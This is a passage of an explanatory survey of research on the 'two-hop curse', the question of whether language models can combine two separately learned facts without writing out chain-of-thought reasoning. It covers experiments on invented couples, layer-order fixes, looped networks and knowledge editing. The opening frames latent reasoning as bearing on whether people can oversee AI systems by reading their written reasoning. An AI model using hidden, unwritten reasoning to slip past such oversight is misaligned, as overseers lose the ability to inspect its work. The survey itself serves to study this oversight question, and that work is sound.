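# The two-hop curse: whether language models can combine two learned facts without writing out their reasoning

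## The question and the experiment that named the curse

A language model can know that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, yet answer incorrectly when asked to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. The same model answers correctly if it can first write out a line such as "Russ's spouse, Hay, was born in Showing". Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) named this failure in *The Two-Hop Curse*. In the strict sense they meant, a model that has learned two facts from separate documents does no better than guessing when it has to combine them without writing anything down. How far this holds affects whether people can oversee AI systems by reading the reasoning they write.

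A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. It gains most of its knowledge of the world in pretraining, when its developers train it on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model a little further on a smaller, more specific set of texts. An experimenter can use fine-tuning to teach a model a fact that nobody has written down before.

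To produce a token, the network runs the text so far through a stack of layers, from first to last, in what is called a forward pass. Llama 3 8B, the Meta model that Balesni and his co-authors used for most of their work, has 32 layers. A pass never returns to an earlier layer, so if layer 20 computes that Russ's spouse is Hay, layer 10 cannot use the result. But once the model has written "Hay", the name is part of the text and is available from the first layer of the next pass.

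"Where was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question because the model has to get from Russ to the spouse, Hay, and then from Hay to the birthplace, Showing. Hay is called the bridge entity, and the question does not name it. The model can write "Hay" before it answers, which is called chain of thought (CoT), or it can answer "Showing" straight away. To answer straight away, it has to do both look-ups inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning, or reasoning without CoT.

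Real facts make it hard to tell whether latent reasoning has happened. A model that names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have first identified the performer as John Lennon. It may also have read many sentences that mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, which would let it answer without that step, or it may have guessed a common answer and been right. These shortcuts are hard to exclude when a model is tested on facts from its pretraining. Invented facts avoid the problem. No web page mentions where Russ's spouse was born, so if the experimenters teach the model only the two separate facts, a correct answer has to come from combining them.

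*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) treats two-hop questions as one case of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion that requires real reasoning, though none of that reasoning appears in its context. Evans and his co-authors expected the two-hop work to show something like the reversal curse, which Evans and others had described in 2023. A model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" does not learn from that sentence to answer who the first woman in space was.

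### 693 invented couples

The design is close to one that Evans described in the slides for an earlier talk, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*. In that scheme, the premises are in separate training documents, the prompt contains none of them, and the model may not use CoT. Balesni and colleagues used 693 triplets, each naming a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. They presented the people as characters from a fictional saga called "Spouses". They chose odd names so that every person and city would be a single token for Llama 3, which makes the answers easier to score.

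Each triplet can yield four question-and-answer pairs. One asks whom Russ is married to, and another asks where Hay was born. The other two ask the two-hop question of where Russ's spouse was born, once with an instruction to answer step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. The researchers trained the model on all four pairs for 450 "demonstrated" triplets. For the other 243, the "undemonstrated" triplets, they trained it only on the single facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test.

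| | Triplets | Single facts | Two-hop, with CoT | Two-hop, without CoT | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 450 | trained | trained | trained | 450 × 4 × 30 = 54,000 |
| Undemonstrated | 243 | trained | tested | tested | 243 × 2 × 30 = 14,580 |

The factor of 30 is the number of paraphrases of each pair, which brings the total to 68,580 training pairs. A model that sees a fact in only one wording tends to memorise the sentence, and varying the wording pushes it to learn the fact itself.

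The demonstrated triplets are there to help the model learn a general procedure (find the spouse, then find the spouse's city) that would carry over to the 243 couples in the test, though the model could instead memorize the 450 two-hop answers. Of the training pairs, 13,500 are two-hop questions with an immediate answer, the same format as the test. The researchers also put 20 solved examples before each test question and let the open-weight models choose only among valid answers, so confusion about the format is an unlikely explanation for a bad score.

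They fine-tuned four models: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. GPT-4o did worse at this than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which the paper tentatively attributes to how OpenAI's fine-tuning service handles new knowledge. Without CoT, every model fell to chance, and Llama's accuracy was zero. In the paper's illustration, the model that has just learned about Russ and Hay answers "Bristol".

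Zero accuracy would be weak evidence by itself, because accuracy counts only the model's top choice, and a model might make progress toward the right answer without ever ranking it first. If training had raised the probability of "Showing" from one in 200 to one in 20, "Bristol" could still rank first every time, and the accuracy would stay at zero. The loss would change, however. For a one-token answer, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so it would drop from 5.3 to 3.0.

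Balesni and colleagues therefore computed the loss twice, once on the correct answers and once after shuffling the answers among the test questions. A model that even slightly favors the right city for Russ's spouse will have a lower loss on the correct answers, while one that has learned only that the answer is some city from the saga will do equally well on both. For Llama and Qwen, the two curves were almost the same throughout training. The axis for Llama's loss runs from 5.4 to 6.4, so the correct city typically got a probability between one in 220 and one in 600, as did a city picked at random from the other answers. This measure therefore detected no partial composition that more training might have strengthened. Balesni and colleagues could not compute the loss for the two OpenAI models, so accuracy is the only evidence for the largest models in the study.

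Changing the mixture of training data did not help Llama either. Leaving out the CoT examples made the model much worse at answering with CoT, and so did leaving out all the two-hop examples. Without CoT, it was at chance in every version.

An obvious objection is that models do not acquire most of their knowledge by fine-tuning on a few hundred invented marriages. The paper replies that the models had clearly learned the facts and not just the sentences, since they could reason with them in writing, and that the reversal curse appears in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. The first point is convincing but does not fully answer the objection. The second is an analogy with a different failure, so a separate test was needed to see whether two-hop questions behave the same way.

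### Two repairs that did not work

One possible cause is that a forward pass goes through the model's layers in only one direction. Researchers think of a model's factual knowledge as stored in particular layers. If Llama stores "Russ is married to Hay" in layer 20 and "Hay was born in Showing" in layer 10, it identifies Hay only after passing the layer that holds Hay's birthplace. It then fails to combine the two facts, although it has learned both.

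The models in the experiment scored at chance, and the order of their layers alone cannot explain a score that low. If facts were stored in layers at random, the marriage would come before the birthplace about half the time, so a model limited only by layer order should get about 50% of two-hop questions right. The figure should be even higher because a model may store a fact in more than one place.

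The authors tested the idea anyway by controlling which layers learned each set of facts. They trained the marriages with only layers 0–12 free to change, then the birthplaces with only layers 12–24 free, and then the two-hop questions with all layers free. They went through the three stages twice so that the model would not forget what it had learned early on. To check that training in stages did no harm by itself, they also ran the same stages with every layer free. Even with the marriages trained into earlier layers than the birthplaces, the model could not answer the two-hop questions without CoT.

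However, training the early layers on a marriage does not guarantee that they produce anything later layers can recognise as Hay. The other fix addressed this more directly. Ordinary training on a two-hop question rewards only the final answer, so a model that memorises "Russ's spouse: Showing" gets the same reward as one that reasons. With CoT, each written step is corrected separately, and the fix was meant to do something similar for the steps inside the network.

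They took the output of layer 10 at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge. In "Who is the spouse of the singer of the song Imagine?" that is the final piece of the word "Imagine", the earliest point at which the model could know that the phrase refers to John Lennon. Call this vector *h*. They then added a penalty for any *h* that did not point to the bridge, and they tried it in two forms:

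- The logit lens puts *h* through the operations that normally come after the last layer and turn the network's state into probabilities for the next token. The penalty is the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the name of the bridge, so it is small when *h* already predicts "John Lennon".
- The embed lens compares *h* with the vector that the model uses for the bridge's name when it reads that name as input. The penalty is small when the two point in the same direction, as measured by their cosine similarity.

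The total loss was *L* = *L*_LM + *c* · *L*_aux, where *L*_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, *L*_aux is the penalty and *c* is its weight. After trying several weights, the authors chose 0.01 for the logit lens and 0.1 for the embed lens.

Neither form of the penalty raised the accuracy without CoT, apparently because the model memorised which bridge went with each training question and did not learn to find the bridge for a new one. The penalty fell all the way on the training questions, but on the test questions the cross-entropy was around 10 and the cosine similarity around 0.2, both close to chance. The attempt therefore failed at the step from Russ to Hay, so it does not show whether a model that had Hay ready at layer 10 could have gone on to Showing. The authors also point out that their penalty rewards the model for finding the bridge but not for using it afterwards. Rewarding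 both would need second-order gradients, which are awkward to compute when training runs across many processors.

By this point, Balesni and colleagues suspected that the problem arose because a model represents the bridge as something to output in one fact and something to look up in the other.

### When both facts appear together

The same models could answer two-hop questions without CoT under two easier conditions. In the first, the authors repeated the fine-tuning but put both facts in a single training document. For example, the model learned to respond to a request about Russ by saying that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The marriage always came before the birthplace, to avoid the reversal curse. In the second, the authors did no fine-tuning. They put the two facts in the prompt, mixed in random order with the facts of ten other triplets, and asked for an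 immediate answer. Llama's accuracy was above zero in both conditions.

The result for shared documents is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning than it looks. When "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" within a few words, training teaches the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. The model can then answer the two-hop question from that association, without using Hay. The invented facts were supposed to exclude this kind of shortcut. Balesni and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why the condition worked.

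They also tried separating the two facts with other material. A sentence or two saying how tall Russ and Hay are and that they like climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy to about 5%, and facts about ten other couples lowered it to chance, although the loss was still better than the loss on random answers.

The success with three other couples does not necessarily show reasoning, even though the model has to pick the right city out of several. A model that had learned only which names and cities share a document would also beat chance, because it would be guessing among four cities instead of all of them. If it recalled the document perfectly, it would be right 25% of the time, well above the 5% observed. One author later agreed that success with shared documents probably does not count as true reasoning, and that a comparison with guessing inside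 the document would have been better. The result is also noisy, since a rerun with a different random seed reached about 25%.

The prompt condition does not have this problem. The model had never seen Russ before, so it could not have learned a link from Russ to Showing. But it did not have to remember either fact, because both were in the text, where the attention mechanism, the part of the network that moves information between positions, could read them. This is some evidence that Llama can chain two relations without writing out its reasoning. It does not show whether Llama can do the same with facts that it has to retrieve from its own weights.

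The line between "the same document" and "separate documents" is usually less sharp than in this experiment, because developers tend to pack several documents into each training sequence to save computation. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (Prato, Sodhani and colleagues, 2025) studies how packing affects a model's ability to combine information from them. The researchers continued the pretraining of three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B) on the Wikipedia articles behind two sets of multi-hop questions, and varied the number of articles per sequence. They drew the articles for each sequence from a single question's list, which contains both relevant articles and distractors.

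Packing helped up to a point. On HotpotQA, one of the two question sets, Gemma answered 58.6% of questions correctly after training on one article at a time, 64.6% with four articles per sequence and 57.7% with ten. The best results mostly came with around four to six. The benefit depended on letting the model attend from one article to another during training and on regrouping the articles on every pass through the data. Without attention between articles, the advantage largely disappeared. When the same pairs of articles stayed together throughout, Gemma scored 57.0%, lower than with no packing.

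The study's title refers to latent reasoning, by which Prato and colleagues mean reasoning without documents to consult at test time. Their models still used chain of thought. They wrote out the titles and contents of the articles they recalled before answering, and did worse when they skipped this step. The study supports the claim that reading related articles in varied combinations helps a model choose and recall the right ones later. It did not test whether this also helps a model combine two facts without writing out its reasoning, so it does not establish a cure for the two-hop curse.

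### From "curse" to "lessons"

The paper appeared on 25 November 2024. Its subtitle claims that language models that learn A→B and B→C do not learn A→C. The authors drew a broad conclusion from the invented couples and a test of nine leading models on real facts: language models lack a general capability for latent multi-hop reasoning. They suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation, like the reversal curse.

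They later posted a notice that newer research contradicted key claims of the paper. In 2025 they released a rewritten version titled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. It still includes the experiment with two invented facts and the result that models fail to combine them without CoT. They dropped the general claim because they had since found that models can succeed when one fact is invented and the other is a real one from pretraining. They now warn that researchers who test only real facts may mistake memorised answers for reasoning, while those who test only invented facts may mistake a product of the artificial setup for a limit of the model. Evans lists the paper under its new title in his primer and tells readers to start with Ryan Greenblatt's more recent posts on the subject, including *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*.

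## Small models trained from scratch and the cause of the failure

Balesni and colleagues hypothesized that their models failed because the output of one look-up didn't work as the input to another. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training adjusts the network's state after "Russ" so that the last layers turn it into the word "Hay". When the model learns that Hay was born in Showing, it starts from the vector it uses when reading the word "Hay". To answer the two-hop question without CoT, the model has to use the first form of Hay in place of the second, but nothing in its training makes the two match. CoT avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it.

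They offered this as speculation, and it is hard to test in a model like Llama 3 because nobody can check all of its pretraining data. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) from scratch on invented facts, so that the researchers know every training example. These experiments are less realistic, since most of the models are trained on strings of symbols or template sentences.

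### Storing every fact twice

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, started from the fact that a forward pass cannot go back to an earlier layer. Suppose a look-up *f* takes a person and a relation and returns another person. The most compact way to find Bob's mother's boss is to use the same look-up twice, as *f*(*f*(Bob, mother), boss). A network that cannot go back must either store one copy of the facts in its earlier layers and another in its later layers, which gives *f*₂(*f*₁(Bob, mother), boss), or memorise the answer to every two-hop question.

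These methods need very different amounts of storage. Picking out one person among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. With 17 relations per person, and leaving aside names and other details, the sums are:

| Method | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One reusable table | 1,000 × 17 × 9.97 | 0.17 million |
| Two copies of the table | 2 × 1,000 × 17 × 9.97 | 0.34 million |
| Every two-hop answer memorised | 1,000 × 17 × 17 × 9.97 | 2.9 million |

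Earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that a fully trained transformer stores up to about 2 bits per parameter. Johnston and his co-authors trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on the relations of 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. They used how well each model answered to calculate how many bits it must have stored under each possible method, then checked which method gave a figure near 2 bits per parameter. Without CoT, storing two copies fitted the results far better than either alternative. With CoT, the models did better than two copies would allow and came close to the efficiency of a single table.

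This evidence is indirect and depends on the figure of 2 bits, but the group's own models reached only about 1.6 on single facts. A more direct method did not confirm it. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the bridge entity from the network's internal states. The entity was no easier to read in models that seemed to compose facts than in those that seemed to have memorised answers.

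Their tests on new questions are more convincing. They removed chosen facts from all the two-hop training questions but kept them in training as single facts. Without CoT, a model could answer a new two-hop question only if the training questions had used its first fact as a first hop and its second fact as a second hop. If either condition was not met, the model did no better than guessing. A fact that appeared in training only as a single fact seems not to have entered either copy.

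This would explain why the models in the 2024 experiment scored at chance rather than the roughly 50% that layer order alone would predict. If composition needs a second copy, and training on single facts doesn't lead the network to make one, composition will fail every time.

### Which fact needs the exposure

A fact has compositional exposure if it appeared in a two-hop question during training, not only on its own. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that varies this exposure separately for each hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) used the same test to look for the cause of the failure.

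Zhang's group invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer network on all the facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The other 5% did not appear in any two-hop training question. The table gives the accuracy on new two-hop questions for this network and for a "looped" version that the group designed as a fix.

| First fact exposed | Second fact exposed | Ordinary network | Looped network |
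|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100% | 100% |
| no | yes | over 80% | 97% |
| yes | no | near 0 | 97% |
| no | no | near 0 | 84% |

The ordinary network learned all the single facts, but it could combine two of them only when the second had appeared as a second hop in training. Ye and colleagues had found the same pattern. When they removed particular facts from only the second position in training, their network failed on questions that needed those facts as a second hop, even if it had often used them as a first hop.

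The undemonstrated couples in the 2024 experiment belong in the bottom row, so these results predict Llama's failure on them. The 450 demonstrated couples did not help because they gave exposure only to other people's marriages and birthplaces. They may also have been too few to teach a general method. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models began to generalise only when they had more than about 5.4 two-hop questions for each exposed fact. The demonstrated couples supplied one question for every two facts.

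Results from small models differ on the first hop. Johnston and colleagues found that a new first fact must also have appeared in two-hop questions during training, while Zhang's network could use one that had not. Ye and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Suppose that "Ann's boss is Hay" has appeared in two-hop questions and "Russ's spouse is Hay" has not. Long training can make the internal states that the two facts produce so similar that the later layers work with either one. The network can then answer a new two-hop question about Russ's spouse because it was trained on two-hop questions about Ann's boss.

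Zhang's data favoured this because each entity was the answer to about 20 facts, nearly all of which had exposure. But each person in Johnston's data was the answer to about 17 facts on average, so shared answers cannot be the whole explanation. Johnston's models were also much smaller, and many were close to their storage limit, which may also have mattered. In the 2024 data, each spouse was the answer to only one fact, so Llama could not have benefited from shared answers.

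### What the later layers learn

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether their network formed a general representation of the bridge entity. The network had usually identified the bridge by layer 5, so they took its state at that point and replaced it with the state that a different fact had produced for the same entity. If the network still gave the right answer, the two states were interchangeable. Early in training they rarely were. States from exposed facts became interchangeable first, just as the network began to answer new questions about exposed facts. States from unexposed facts became interchangeable later, as the network began to answer questions with unexposed first hops.

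So the first half of the network worked, and the failure occurred in the second half. For a single fact such as Hay's birthplace, the lower layers find "Showing" and the upper layers only have to pass it on. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using a simple linear map to predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts and much worse for two-hop questions. They also stopped the last three layers from reading the earlier part of the input. This hardly affected accuracy on single facts but reduced it almost to zero on two-hop questions.

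In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Hay and have to look up a birthplace, which they never have to do when the network trains on single facts. To test whether this caused the failure, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on the unexposed facts. They fed in the internal states that the lower layers produce for the entity and the relation, instead of the words themselves, and trained the upper layers to output the answer. The network became much better at two-hop questions about these facts, even though its training included no such questions.

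This may also explain why storing the birthplaces in later layers did not help in the 2024 experiment. Llama still learned each birthplace by reading the spouse's name, and was never trained to retrieve it from the internal state that "Russ's spouse" produces.

### Looped layers

Zhang and colleagues' other repair was to run the input through the same four layers twice instead of through eight different layers. Both hops can then use the same stored facts, so the network no longer needs a second copy. Accuracy on questions with two unexposed facts rose from near zero to 84%, although an appendix to the paper gives about 60% for the looped model. On real facts from Wikidata, two looped models that the group trained from scratch scored 62% and 66% on such questions. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also reports that reusing layers lets a network combine facts that it never combined in training.

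Looping makes it possible to test the original hypothesis by itself, because both hops use the same stored facts. A missing copy can no longer cause the failure, but the form of the bridge still can. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on two separate sets of 500 entities. Its looped network learned the single facts of both sets but was trained on two-hop questions about only one. It scored 71.1% on new two-hop questions about that set and 8.3% on those about the other.

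After the first pass, the network gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1, even in the unexposed set. But the state that held this information was badly formed as an input, with a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to the vector that the network uses when it reads the entity's name.

Fu and colleagues corrected the form without any further training. Between the two passes, they replaced the state *h* with a mixture:

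*h* ← (1 − α)*h* + α · *e*

Here *e* is the normalised input vector of the entity to which the network currently assigns the highest probability, and α sets the strength of the correction. Accuracy on the unexposed set rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and to nearly 100% with α at about 0.5. Nothing else had changed, so the mismatch must have caused nearly all of the remaining failure. This result is the most direct support for Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis, at least in looped networks. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) applies a related idea to pretrained models.

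An ordinary network lacks both the second copy and the right form of the bridge. The 2024 experiment used a penalty to train Llama to represent the bridge at layer 10, and this double lack may be why the penalty would not have been enough even if its effect had carried over to new couples. Ye and colleagues could read the right bridge from the network's state for 92% of exposed facts when the network could still answer only the two-hop questions it had memorised.

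It is less clear that loops would fix this failure in a real language model. Fu and colleagues trained their symbolic models to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) turned the same kind of data into short sentences and compared the two kinds of training. Neither the plain looped network nor DiscoLoop, which Fu's group built on their correction, got more than 1.2% of the unexposed questions right with either kind of training.

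Zhang and Chen think plain looping needs more two-hop questions per fact than they used. They gave their models two for each exposed fact, while Zili Zhang's group gave about seven. They argue that DiscoLoop fails because it can copy its first-pass guess in the second pass, so it gets less practice at looking facts up.

They then built a looped network called Baton, which feeds the bridge into the second pass as an input vector and, in its best version, prevents this copying. When they trained that version only on answers, it solved nearly all the unexposed questions. When they trained it on every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell. Final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86% across runs. The model could still recall both facts as its accuracy fell, so it was losing the ability to combine them.

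### Can training data do the same?

Writing better training data would be simpler than changing the architecture. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, June 2026) tried this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a friend, an enemy, and details such as a birthday and a university. The researchers pretrained a small GPT-2 model on everyone's biography. For half the people, they added text in nine combinations of formats, most of which joined two facts. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of that half and tested it on everyone else.

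These are some of the results for two-hop questions:

| Added text | Example | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Friend not named | "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Friend named | "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both, as sentences and as structured data | | 0.76 | 0.01 |

No format raised two-hop accuracy above 0.02 for the unexposed people. The model had learned the facts about them, answering single questions with up to 97% accuracy, but it never got the two-hop question right, even when it answered both single questions correctly. These people had no exposure in either hop, so the result agrees with the bottom row of Zhang and colleagues' test and extends it from symbols to English sentences.

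The 0.76 for exposed people is weaker evidence of composition. A sentence such as the one about Marcus Halloway's friend states the answer to a two-hop question, and the added text covered the exposed people in the test as well as those in the fine-tuning set, so the model could have remembered the answer without working out who the friend was. The failure of the sentences that name the friend supports this explanation. They contain all the information, but the model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane" without linking Ashford to Marcus. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable method.

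Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at chance even for exposed people. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data a model needs grows exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers it needs grows linearly.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that latent composition requires exposure during pretraining. However, in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) got composition without any two-hop training. Besides the single facts, they trained their models to repeat each bridge entity, so that the input "Hay" gives the output "Hay". They call these examples the identity bridge. In the simplest data, with one relation for each hop, this was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on two-hop questions.

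The identity bridge seems to be just what the output-versus-input hypothesis calls for, but it works in an unexpected way. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which every input token adds a score to each possible answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. In terms of Russ and Hay:

1. The repetition examples make "Hay" raise the score of "Hay", and the birthplace makes it raise the score of "Showing".
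2. The marriage requires "Russ" to raise the score of "Hay" as well.
3. Training favours solutions in which tokens share the same pattern of scores. (Mathematically, it keeps down the nuclear norm of the table of scores, which is the sum of its singular values.) "Russ" therefore takes over part of Hay's pattern, including the higher score for "Showing".
4. The word for "birthplace" raises the scores of all cities above those of all people, and "Showing" wins.

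The model has learned to associate Russ directly with Showing, so it does not need to identify Hay first. Lin and colleagues proved that, for the simplest data, this model answers every two-hop question correctly with the identity bridge and fails without it. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) independently reached a similar explanation in *Feature Resemblance*. Because "Russ" and "Hay" both lead to the answer "Hay", training gives them similar representations, and what the model learns about Hay carries over to Russ.

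A direct association works less well when Russ has a spouse, a boss and a neighbour who were born in different cities, because linking Russ to all three cities does not identify which one the question is about. Accuracy did fall steadily as the researchers increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, in GPT-2 and in three more modern designs. Starting from smaller weights or penalising large ones recovered much of the lost accuracy. Those changes also brought the state for "Russ's spouse" closer to the state for "Hay", which may mean these models were doing something more like two look-ups.

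Karmim's claim is therefore too broad. Zhang and colleagues got two networks to combine unexposed facts, one by training its upper layers differently and the other by looping its layers, although both had seen many two-hop questions about other facts. Lin's models had seen none, but they succeeded most clearly where a shortcut was enough. Karmim and colleagues showed that exposure was necessary for the data formats they tried under ordinary training, and they say that other training objectives remain untested.

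## One new fact and one the model already knew

The experiment with invented couples left open whether Llama cannot do two look-ups in one forward pass or struggles only when both facts are new. In the revised version of their paper, Balesni and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with semi-synthetic questions, which join an invented fact to a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. Llama had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked it who created Nadia's favorite language, and it had to answer without writing anything first.

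The researchers made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, each linking fictional people to one kind of real thing, and trained separate models on each set. Across 63 types of question, the models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without CoT. If they could combine any two facts they recalled, and recall of each fact was independent, they would have answered about 64% (0.99 × 0.65), more than three times as many.

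Even so, 20% is enough to show latent reasoning. Nadia is invented, so the model cannot have memorised the answer, but it could sometimes guess. In another of the paper's examples, Nadia comes from Finland, which a model might infer from her surname. To check for guessing, the researchers compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on randomly shuffled answers and found that it was much lower on the correct ones.

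Zhiyun Shi later ran almost the same benchmark for *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* and also tested Llama before fine-tuning it on the invented facts. Llama answered 8% of the two-hop questions correctly before fine-tuning and 17% after. About half of the final score may therefore come from guessing, but the rest requires both facts.

Shi calls this 17% the two-hop curse, whereas Balesni and his co-authors call their 20% a success. Balesni's group was asking whether models can combine facts at all, and compared the 20% with the zero they had found for invented couples. Shi compares the 17% with the 67% that Llama gets when the question names the real thing directly, and uses "two-hop curse" for any learned fact that a model can state but not use.

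Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference. These models had trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) instead of one, with a lower learning rate and only one wording of each fact. Preliminary experiments indicated that none of these changes explained the difference in results. The paper doesn't report a similar check on the number of facts, which fell from nearly 1,400 to about 20 per model. The models also succeeded without seeing any two-hop questions in training, though small models seem to need such examples.

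### Where the model has to store the new fact

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, had introduced the semi-synthetic design and looked inside the network to see how it works. Suppose a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then has to say what language people speak in his city. They proposed that three groups of components take part:

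1. Upstream components read "John Doe" and turn it into a query.
2. Informative components, which stored the new fact when fine-tuning changed their weights, respond to the query with "Tokyo".
3. Downstream components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

The upstream and downstream groups are called extractive structures. The model learns them during pretraining, and fine-tuning only has to store the new fact where they can use it.

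To find the informative components of OLMo-7b, an open model, the researchers estimated how much the right answer's score would rise if they put only one component's fine-tuned weights into the original model, repeating this for every component. When the new fact was the first hop, the important changes were in early and middle layers, at the words "John Doe". They then tried a new fact as the second hop. The model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and had to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. This time the important changes were in late layers, at the end of the question.

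They tested this by fine-tuning only some of the layers. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, counting from zero, so lower is better.

| Layers that could change | New fact is the first hop | New fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the single facts perfectly in the first three cases, but whether it could combine them depended on where it had stored them. When training could change every layer, it stored facts in both places, because a sentence about Tokyo's mayor doesn't indicate which hop the fact will later be used for. OLMo could therefore use a new fact as a second hop even if that fact had never been used that way in training. The small networks trained from scratch could not do this.

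These ranks are a less strict measure than Balesni and colleagues' accuracy, because the model only has to order a fixed list of answers. Composition also appeared only at certain learning rates, and Feng and colleagues reported the ones where it was most reliable.

They think models learn extractive structures in pretraining when they meet a consequence of a fact they already know. To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and paired 20 real cities with 20 animals. If Tokyo goes with the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on the facts and implications for 80 people, then taught them only the "dax" facts for 20 others. The models were much worse at working out the new people's animals if they had seen the first 80 people's implications before the facts, although they learned the training sentences in either order.

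The link between Tokyo and the tiger was itself invented, so the models were combining two new pieces of knowledge. But Tokyo was a familiar bridge, and the models had already seen the tiger in implications about other people. Their success is therefore compatible with Llama's failure on the invented couples, where the bridge was also new and Llama had not seen the birthplace in any such implications.

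Known facts also differ in how well a model can build on them. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent. They taught models that Paris goes with the crab, for example, and tested whether the models would give the same animal for Munich. To answer, a model has to use its knowledge that both cities are in Europe. Across 70 relations, success correlated strongly with how accurately a linear classifier could read the known fact from the model's state at the subject's name, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of the 11 models. Whether the model could recall the fact was a weaker predictor.

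### Where the second hop reads the bridge

Researchers on knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, have found the same problem. The MQuAKE benchmark tests whether an edited model can answer multi-hop questions that depend on the new fact. One edit changes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvia. The model should then say that the official language of her country is Latvian, but after ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B answers "Latvia".

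Many of the benchmark's questions do not test this ability. If the edit changes the last fact in the chain, the answer is the word the model was just trained to output, and after ordinary fine-tuning the model gets 81–89% of such questions right. Shi therefore focused on 213 questions in which the edit changes the first fact and the model had already learned the second.

Shi first looked for the layers at which an unedited model reads the bridge. A phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" describes the bridge without naming it. The test, called patching, had three steps:

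1. Run the model on a neutral sentence, "This is about Russia", and save its internal state at the word "Russia" at one layer.
2. Run it on a question about the country described by the phrase, and replace the state at the end of the phrase, at the same layer, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and see whether the model now answers correctly.

Qwen answered 6% of these questions correctly without patching and 34% when the question named the country. Patching at layers 2–10 raised accuracy to as much as 20%, but patching at late layers did little because the entity appeared too late for the second look-up. Shi also blocked later words from attending to the phrase from a given layer onward, to find the layer by which they had received the bridge entity from it. Blocking from layer 24 of 28 preserved 99% of the correct answers, so the transfer was complete by then.

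Shi then compared the model's state at the bridge phrase with the original model's state at the new entity's name. At layer 24, the relative squared distance between the two states was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning. The model had learned to output "Latvia", but its state at "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" was no closer to the state for Latvia.

Patching the correct state into the fine-tuned models raised their accuracy from at most 28% to about 54% on one form of the questions. When the patched state came from the old entity or an unrelated one, accuracy was 20% or less. This is good evidence that the models could still do the second look-up but were not receiving the right bridge entity.

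### Training the bridge into a readable form

Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, trains the model to represent the bridge as it would if it had read the name. It adds this penalty to the training loss:

*L*_read = ‖*h*_t(*d*(*s*)) − *e*_t(*o*)‖² / ‖*e*_t(*o*)‖²

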